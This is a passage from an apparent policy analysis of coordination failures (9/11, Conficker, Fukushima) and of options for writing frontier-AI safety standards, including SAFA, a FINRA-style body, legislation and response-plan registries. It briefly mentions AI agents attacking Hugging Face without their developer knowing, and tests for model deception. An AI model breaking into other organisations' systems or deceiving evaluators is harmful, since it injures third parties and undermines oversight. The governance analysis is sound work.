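On 11 September 2001, New York's police and fire departments had far less time. The second tower collapsed 102 minutes after the first plane hit. That July, the mayor had updated a directive that called for a single incident commander, chosen according to the type of emergency. But each department still considered its operations independent, and they set up command posts in different places.

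When the South Tower collapsed at 9:59, a fire chief ordered everyone out of the North Tower within a minute, without knowing that the other tower had fallen. The department's protocol for an imminent collapse included repeating "Mayday" constantly, but the evacuation orders did not follow it, and most did not mention the South Tower's collapse. At least 24 of the at most 32 fire companies in the North Tower received the instruction. Some left, while others stopped to help civilians who could not walk, waited for colleagues or sat down to rest. Several survivors believed they would have hurried more if they had known about the collapse.

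A police officer who had seen the tower fall gave his rescue teams the same instruction and told them why. They heard him clearly and started down. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the police teams were few, had stronger radios and were all on the right channel, while many firefighters never heard the order. Still, the 9/11 Commission concluded that the radios were not the main cause of the firefighters' deaths, which makes it more likely that the wording mattered.

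The emergency telephone service had the same problem on a larger scale. By 8:57 fire chiefs had decided that both towers should be evacuated, but nobody told the 911 operators. For the next hour, many operators kept giving callers the standard advice for high-rise fires, which was to stay where they were.

The divided command explains only part of what went wrong. No police helicopter predicted either collapse before the South Tower fell, and a fire department boat reported that collapse as soon as the police did, but the news did not reach the fire chiefs on the scene. The Commission declined to estimate how many deaths the lack of coordination between the departments caused, and it found that this did not harm the evacuation of civilians. Thomas Von Essen, the former fire commissioner, rejected criticism of the response more broadly, saying it had not been "a case study or a tabletop drill",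 according to CBS News.

### Joining agencies without merging them

The responders at the Pentagon that morning used the Incident Command System. Californian fire services had developed it in the 1970s, after agencies fighting the same wildfires struggled with one another's terms, radios and chains of command. The system uses the same job titles and basic structure for every incident, and the agencies involved work from a common plan. They keep their own staff, budgets and legal powers.

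The Arlington County Fire Department established command four minutes after the plane hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. The FBI still led the federal response, and the defence secretary kept control of the building. At 9:55 the incident commander ordered responders away from the damaged section. It partly collapsed two minutes later without injuring any of them.

The Pentagon was a much easier site, with a single incident close to the ground and no other buildings nearby. Responders there also had trouble with radios and with units that turned up uninvited. But the agencies in the region had trained together and used the system almost daily, according to Firehouse's *9/11 Report Cites Need For Unified Command*. The Commission credits their trust in one another as much as the system itself. In New York, the latest version of the directive was only weeks old, and the departments had not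 made its principle part of how they worked. A common procedure that people use every day probably helps much more than a better one they first read during a disaster.

### The worm that supplied its own standard

The best case for managing with few standards is the fight against Conficker, a computer worm that infected millions of Windows machines from November 2008. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new internet addresses a day to check for instructions from the worm's author. Security researchers, Microsoft and the companies that manage internet addresses, who became known as the Conficker Working Group, decided to register or block every address before the author could use it.

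The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes a group with no formal goals and no power to assign tasks. Most members called the versions of the Conficker worm A, B, B++, C and E, while Microsoft called them A, B, C, D and E, so "Conficker C" could mean two different programs. Translating between the names was easy because there were only two lists of five.

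In March 2009 the group had less than three weeks to prepare for a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 countries' internet domains. It sent the domains' administrators a standard briefing, and most agreed to help, although some worried about their countries' laws. On 1 April, when the new version became active, the group blocked all the addresses.

The group succeeded partly because the worm's formula gave everyone a common standard. Researchers who had worked out the formula could calculate exactly which addresses the worm would try on any date, so nobody had to negotiate a definition of "dangerous address", and anyone could check the list. The group also wrote a few rules where trust was low. It stored the data from infected machines at Georgia Tech, a neutral site for the competing companies, under agreements on who could use the data.

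Blocking had to be nearly perfect, and the group failed twice in March, when human error left two or three addresses unregistered (the study gives both numbers) and more machines received the new version. Members noted that volunteers are hard to hold to account, and some thought two or three paid staff might have prevented the mistakes.

The group did much worse at cleaning infected machines. At least five million still carried the worm when the study was written, and one member called this part of the work an "absolute failure". For blocking, the group had a daily list and an obvious test of success, but it had no agreed goal for clean-up and no systematic way of contacting internet providers. Clean-up also depended on millions of owners, who often did not know their machines were infected. A standard notice to providers might have helped, but owners would still have had no reason to act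 and there would have been no money to pay people to help them, so the failure is only weak evidence that more standards are needed. The favourable verdict on blocking also deserves some caution, because it comes largely from interviews with 15 of the group's own members.

### A scale for nuclear events

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, from an anomaly to a major accident, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990 to help countries explain events to the public. It standardises vocabulary and, to some extent, measurement, but it does not specify when to evacuate.

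During the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan and the United States used the same scale to rate nuclear accidents but had very different thresholds for action. On the second day, Japan told people within 20 km to leave, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 km away. Japan's order came long before it gave the accident its final rating. It first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident began. A government has an obvious reason to prefer a low rating for its own accident, but better estimates of the radioactive release could also explain the change, so the change is ambiguous evidence of self-serving interpretation.

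This was confusing, but tying evacuation to the scale would probably have done more damage. If evacuation had required a rating of 7, people would have waited a month to leave.

### Which conditions matter most

A short deadline and many parties are neither necessary nor sufficient for coordination to fail. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost even though only two teams were involved and they had nine months. The Conficker Working Group had three weeks to coordinate across more than a hundred countries, and it blocked almost all the domains the worm could use. But each condition makes the other harder to handle. If clearing up a misunderstanding takes a ten-minute call, a coordinator who has to do this for all 66 pairs among 12 actors needs 11 hours. With one common reference, the coordinator needs only one call per actor, which takes two hours in total.

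Coordination without shared standards looks more dangerous when actions are tightly linked. The navigators' software accepted the wrong numbers without anybody reading them, and a single unregistered address could let the Conficker worm update. But the Conficker group compared its list with the worm's behaviour every day and fixed its mistakes. The navigators could also have checked the thruster data, but did not know they could. Having someone who can check a claim, and does, separates the successes from the failures better than any other condition.

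The evacuation of the North Tower and the phrase "at take-off" in the Tenerife collision both support the condition about a single word. This danger is easy to remove, because people only have to standardize the few words that trigger action. The historical evidence is thinnest for self-serving interpretation, but the game with two scales shows why it should matter. Frontier AI labs have the incentive, because a lab's own rating of its model decides which safeguards it has to pay for.

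A handful of cases can't prove any of this. People study disasters more often than the many days when two organisations cooperate well enough despite using different definitions, so these cases may make different definitions look more dangerous than they usually are.

### The case against early standards

One reasonable argument for waiting to adopt a shared standard is that actors may keep using it after it stops being useful, because replacing it also requires coordination. Suppose 12 actors use a test that has become too easy for the newest models. Each would lose 3 by replacing it and gain 5, but the gain would come only once all 12 had switched, so nobody wants to go first. AI changes quickly enough for this to happen often. Members of the Conficker group had a similar worry, and none of them recommended a permanent organisation to handle every threat, because every threat is different.

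A common label can also make different things look alike. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated level 7 on the nuclear scale, although Japan's regulator estimated in April 2011 that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. If two labs each rated a model "High" under a common scheme, they might have used tests of very different difficulty, and readers would be less likely to ask about the tests than they are now.

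The most serious objection is that actors who have to agree will settle on a minimum that the least willing can accept. Suppose three labs put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into security and agree on a minimum of 3. If the two stricter labs then relax to the minimum, the total falls from 15 to 9, which leaves the public much worse off if security depends on the labs' total effort. But if it depends only on the weakest lab, as it may when thieves can choose their target, the public is better off because the lowest effort has risen from 2 to 3.

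Defenders of early standards can answer most of these objections by choosing carefully what to standardise. Standards for contact points, units, dates and the fields of an incident report go out of date slowly. Actors can give a test an expiry date, so that nobody has to be the first to abandon it, and they can publish the raw results next to the label. A minimum standard need not stop a lab from doing more, although somebody has to notice when the stricter labs relax. The Conficker group's most common recommendation was also modest: to have mailing lists, chat rooms and data-sharing systems ready before the next threat.

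People who postpone a common procedure until they fully understand the danger may have to invent it during an emergency, as New York's departments did. The World Internet Conference suggests starting with joint evaluations and an exchange of methods, and exploring mutual recognition later. That order makes sense for measurement, but there is little reason to wait before agreeing on a few shared terms and an emergency procedure. The objections to common standards are strongest for capability thresholds, because the labs still disagree about what they are trying to prevent, and a common threshold set now would probably be weak or wrong.

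### The least that would help

| Condition | Least standardisation that would help | What can stay different |
|---|---|---|
| **Little time** | A rehearsed procedure for the first hour, with one contact and one channel for each actor | How each actor investigates |
| **Tightly linked actions** | Units and a format for the data that pass between actors, with a trial run against a known answer | Each actor's internal tools |
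| **Many parties** | One reference list of terms and one report form, to which each actor maps its own | Private definitions |
| **One word that triggers different acts** | A fixed meaning for that word, and a rule that every order names the action and the reason | All other vocabulary |
| **Gains from self-serving interpretation** | A threshold that outsiders can observe, applied by somebody who does not gain from the result | Stricter thresholds of an actor's own |
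| **Claims that nobody can check** | A minimum record of raw results, scoring rule and date, open to at least one independent checker | Test methods |

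## Who should write the common standards and response plans?

Labs could write the common terms, report forms and emergency procedures together, separately or under government supervision, or legislatures could impose them. Each option has influential supporters, and some labs support more than one.

### The labs' planned authority

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and appears not to have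 launched by early December.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 (2026) relays The Information's reporting that SAFA would have four tasks. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set out how labs should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. Accreditation is urgent because the companies that signed the White House accord are already hiring auditors.

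The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to supplement its tests. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's technical expertise. Two bodies testing the same model could catch each other's mistakes, but a lab might try to choose the more lenient one.

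The membership rules are also undecided. SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models need an assessment. The planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and some people in the industry worry that these developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

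The list of possible leaders includes Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, is a possible scientific adviser. She has a lot of expertise, but METR might itself want accreditation from SAFA. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list.

SAFA's main advantage is that the labs know their models best and can start without a new law. The White House also told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. But Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers are unknown. A lab that disliked its assessment might leave. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier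 Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public fears by founding one. A published standard could still be useful without penalties, since a regulator or court could later compare a lab's conduct with it.

### The FINRA model

SAFA's planners modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms. To make a new rule, FINRA normally has to submit a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial regulator, which invites public comments and decides whether to approve it. FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry, and they can appeal to the SEC and then to a court.

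Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in July 2026 that kept the government's role. His plan, quoted in the Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. It would update its tests every quarter at first and eventually write secret ones, so that labs could not train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

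| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who takes part** | Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public, by law | Frontier labs, voluntarily at first; later, anyone who wants to deploy a frontier model in the US | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first; the wider rules are undecided |
| **Who supervises it** | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody in government |
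| **Strongest sanction** | A ban from the industry | No deployment in the US | Unknown |

SAFA would therefore copy FINRA's private ownership without the compulsory membership and public supervision that give FINRA its authority. The labs originally wanted a different arrangement. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his plan that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, had publicly opposed the idea.

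Hassabis's version has attracted broad support in the industry. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella among those who endorsed it. Industry money could pay for specialists and computing power that CAISI cannot afford, while federal oversight would make it harder for the labs to write rules that suit only themselves. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), but that now looks very unlikely.

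One objection is that foreign companies have little reason to submit to an American body. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only incentive in the plan is access to the US market, and that China had called for a global organisation open to all countries. Market access is a strong incentive for a company that sells subscriptions, but a much weaker one for a company that publishes open models abroad, because Americans could download its models anyway.

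The timing of the review is another weakness, because a test 30 days before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. FINRA has had a similar problem with the limits of its authority. After the financier Bernard Madoff confessed to an enormous fraud in 2008, FINRA said it had authority over his brokerage business but not the investment-advice business where the fraud took place.

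### Each company for its own products

Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. He thinks each company should make sure its own products are safe, and that no private or public body should govern AI. Huang similarly called safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves.

Letting each company write its own standards and plans would avoid several problems. Engineers can change their company's procedure in a day, without waiting for a committee. If five labs use five different methods, a mistake in one method does not affect them all. Small developers would also be less likely to have to follow a standard that their largest rivals wrote. And a company that sells a dangerous product may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has some reason to be careful.

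But lawsuits come after the damage, and a lab does not bear all the harm it could cause. Electricity companies would also keep receiving warnings they could not compare. Zuckerberg's position works best for faults that mainly hurt a company's own customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. It works much less well when a model is stolen or an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, because the victims never chose the product.

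### Duties set by law

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June plan would instead have Congress turn state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, stop states from making their own, and strengthen CAISI. Both companies are also helping to plan SAFA, so they may see it as a stopgap or as a way to influence a later law.

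The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a third design in *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance*. A regulator would set binding minimum standards and could never lower them. It could also intervene in emergencies that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would legislate on much of what the White House accord covers.

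Australia has gone further than Congress. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
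- publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. The government has not published a draft bill, a start date or the thresholds for which companies it would cover.

On the same day, it released and accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare portal breach. One was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another was to explore protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman points out that the announcement of the six duties mentions no limit on how officials may use what companies report. Without such a limit, companies may report as little as the law allows.

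Only a law can bind a lab that does not want to take part, and legislators answer to the people an accident would harm. The usual objections are that legislatures are slow and know little about AI. Australia's design partly addresses both, because parliament would set the slow-changing duties and specialists would update the standards. A bigger problem is that Australia is a fairly small market, so a lab that found the duties too expensive could stop selling there while its AI agents could still reach Australian websites.

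California's 2026 laws on independent verification and auditor registration address the narrower question of who may vouch for a lab. A public register shows officials who the auditors are, but it does not prove they are competent or independent. If SAFA accredited auditors as well, a lab might face two lists of auditors with different requirements. Governments could also license several private standard-setters and let labs choose between them. Competition might keep costs down, but labs would be tempted to choose the most lenient one, so officials would have to be willing to withdraw licences.

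### How Europe wrote its code

The European Union has tried a mix of these approaches. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. The EU's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and government. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. One was Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The experts published three drafts for comment and the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

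OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese labs was among the first signatories. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the code placed a disproportionate burden on developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, said developers had too much influence because they had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had fewer chances to speak. Civil society groups also objected when a later draft made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The final code's chapter on safety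 and security applies only to signatories whose models pose a "systemic risk" under the Act, meaning the most capable models. It requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The process shows that a thousand participants can produce a usable text in a little over nine months if a small group of independent experts writes it, though complaints from both sides do not prove that the code struck the right balance. The Act also helped because it had already set the basic duties, so companies could argue about the code but could not remove those duties. SAFA would not be backed by a law, and no one has reported that it would have seats for civil society.

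### When competitors may agree

A standards body run by competitors must also comply with antitrust law. American courts usually judge product standards by weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, so a common test of whether models have dangerous biological knowledge is probably lawful. Courts are much harsher on agreements to fix prices or limit output. If several labs agreed to delay all new models by six months, a court might treat the delay as a limit on output.

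Labs that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous might violate antitrust law, even if their intentions were good. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, which was a matter for Congress. The labs would be making a very similar argument.

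Companies can also use a safety standard to keep out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a private association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model safety code, which was used across the United States. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they were not immune from an antitrust claim. Developers of open models could bring a similar case if SAFA's founders wrote a standard that only closed models could meet. For example, the standard might require developers to withdraw a dangerous model after release, which they can't do once thousands of people have downloaded it.

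People disagree about whether labs need a waiver from antitrust law. Those in favour can point to the lawsuits over alleged coordination to "pace" development, because even a company that expects to win may avoid meetings that could lead to years of litigation. Opponents can reply that ordinary standards work is already lawful, and that companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. A broad waiver could also protect a cartel. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies with open and balanced procedures can face, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

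A narrow antitrust exemption seems better than a broad one or none. It could cover sharing test methods and incident data, much as the 2015 cybersecurity law covers sharing signs of attacks. Labs would still need the government's approval for any agreement on the pace of development. A FINRA-style body would have an advantage, since courts have sometimes held that antitrust law does not apply where the SEC supervises the rules. An American exemption would not protect labs from European competition authorities.

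### A registry of response plans

Standards describe what actors have in common. In a crisis, each of them also needs to know what the others will do. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if this happens, we will do that" plans in advance. It would work in five steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios.
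2. Each actor files a plan in a standard form, naming the trigger, the action and the people or money set aside for it.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. Actors with good plans receive benefits, such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power. They may also put up a bond, a sum of money they lose if the trigger occurs and they do not act.
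5. The panel updates the library after drills and real incidents.

Suppose the scenario is that somebody steals a model that can break into the control system dozens of electricity companies use. The first plans might look like this:

| Who files | If | Then | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab** | It confirms the theft | It tells the national cyber agency within 24 hours | An outside forensic company |
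| **Cyber agency** | A lab reports a theft | It checks the report and warns the electricity companies within 48 hours | The same forensic company |
| **Cloud provider** | The agency sends it technical traces of the stolen model | It suspends customers who are running the model within 6 hours | Two engineers on call |
| **Electricity companies** | The agency names their control system | They cut remote access within 4 hours and run equipment by hand | Crews for 72 hours |

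Each plan looks reasonable on its own, but together they fail. The electricity companies might not cut remote access until 24 + 48 + 4 = 76 hours after the lab confirms the theft. The cloud provider is waiting for traces that nobody has promised to send to the agency. The lab and the agency are both counting on a forensic company that may have only one team available. The maker of the control system has not filed a plan. If it needs ten days to repair the flaw, the electricity companies will run out of crews a week before the repair is finished.

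The authority could ask the lab to report a suspected theft within two hours and include the traces. The agency would pass on the warning, marked as unconfirmed, within another two hours. The electricity companies could then cut access after eight hours instead of 76. Some alarms would be false, so the companies might first cut only the connections they can easily do without. The maker could promise a temporary fix within three days, and the agency could hire a different forensic company.

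Publishing these plans would be risky, because a thief who read them would know to wait until the crews ran out. Mengesha suggests that many people could see the scenarios while only the authority and the relevant actors could see the plans. The public could not then tell whether the plans were any good, but the authority could at least publish who had filed a plan and who had taken part in a drill.

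A second danger is that actors will make promises they do not intend to keep. A bond helps only if it is large enough. Suppose that acting on a trigger means taking a model offline for a week, at a cost of *C*, and that there is a probability *p* that somebody can prove the trigger occurred. A lab that cares only about money will keep its promise if the bond *B* satisfies:

*B* > *C* / *p*

If the week offline costs $30 million and the chance of proof is 50%, the bond must exceed $60 million. With a $10 million bond, a lab that did nothing would lose only $5 million on average. Better access for outside evaluators would raise the chance of proof, so a smaller bond would be enough.

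However, larger bonds give labs more reason to game their triggers. A lab with $60 million at stake will want a trigger that almost never occurs, such as a theft that a court has confirmed. A more candid lab with a clear trigger would run a greater risk of losing its money. The panel should therefore write the same trigger for every lab and let each lab choose only its response. Scores for good plans can also be gamed, because a consultant can write an impressive plan for a company that has nobody to carry it out. An unannounced drill would be a better test of the company's readiness than reading the plan. Mengesha also warns that companies or officials may steer the choice of scenarios to serve their own interests, and that actors may mistake a filed plan for real preparation.

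The registry would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible and no trigger would have prompted it to act. It could have helped Australia, because a plan filed in advance would have named the right contact and set a deadline. OpenAI would then have had less reason to wait for weeks and then write to a public inbox. The proposal is tentative and needs a trial. Mengesha thinks a first version needs only a few scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises.

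### Channels and powers for a crisis

The registry relies on actors foreseeing roughly what will happen. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) focus more on how governments and companies would communicate and make decisions during a crisis. They think rivalry between the United States and China makes binding global rules close to impossible for now. A crisis might briefly change that, so they want governments to have agreements ready to sign. They cite an American draft on limiting hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, that was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

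Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency lines between labs and governments, and back-channels between states, similar to the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Testing institutes would have a formal role in crises, and their international network would host teams to respond across borders. Governments would also prepare emergency powers, such as the power to demand data quickly or impose temporary restrictions. These powers would take effect under set conditions and have limits that courts could enforce.

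These proposals complement Mengesha's. A hotline helps when the electricity companies' crews run out and no plan covers the situation, and having a plan means the people on the hotline don't have to invent everything. The proposals differ mainly in who holds the power. Under the registry, actors choose their own responses and disclose them, whereas Chatham House would give the state new powers to intervene, though these would still depend on somebody noticing the emergency.

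Past crises have a mixed record of producing lasting cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic produced little lasting cooperation. They conclude that a crisis is more likely to lead to good rules if it harms all the major powers equally and institutions already exist to deal with it. The incidents of 2026 fit this fairly well. Australia announced a law within two months of disclosing its breach, while the United States, whose government had suffered much less, agreed only to a voluntary accord.

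The companies' part may be the hardest to achieve. Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to agree on roles that would hold in a crisis despite competition, but they admit that current conditions are highly unfavourable. They suggest starting with evidence-gathering, which is also easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to stop work.

### Choosing an author

The ratings in the table are judgements, and for SAFA and the FINRA-style body they concern plans that may change.

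| Author | Expertise | Independence from labs | Speed | Reach | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFA** | High | Low | Months | Its members | None known |
| **FINRA-style body** | High, with industry money | Medium | Months for a voluntary start, longer for a law | Models deployed in the US | Strong once review is compulsory |
| **Each company** | High for its own models | None | Days | One company | Only over its own staff and users |
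| **Legislature and regulator** | Low at first | High, if well funded | Often years | One jurisdiction | Strong |
| **Joint code backed by law** | High | Medium | About nine months, once the law exists | Signatories, with the law covering the rest | Through the law |

No author does well in every column, but the work can be divided. Labs are best placed to draft test methods and formats for sharing jailbreaks, which need expertise and change quickly. Established international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization work slowly but have broad membership, so they could maintain basic terms and report forms. Legislatures should decide who must report an incident, to whom and by when, because labs would gain most by interpreting those rules in their own favour. A public authority should run the registry of response plans, because labs, electricity companies and government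 agencies would all have to file them.

The main difficulty is connecting these parts. If a law required labs to follow whatever SAFA published, SAFA's founders could weaken the law by editing a document. ARI's rule that standards can never fall would prevent this, but it could force everyone to keep using a test that had become useless. A regulator could avoid both problems by fixing the level of protection and letting specialists change the test, provided they explain publicly why the new test is at least as demanding.
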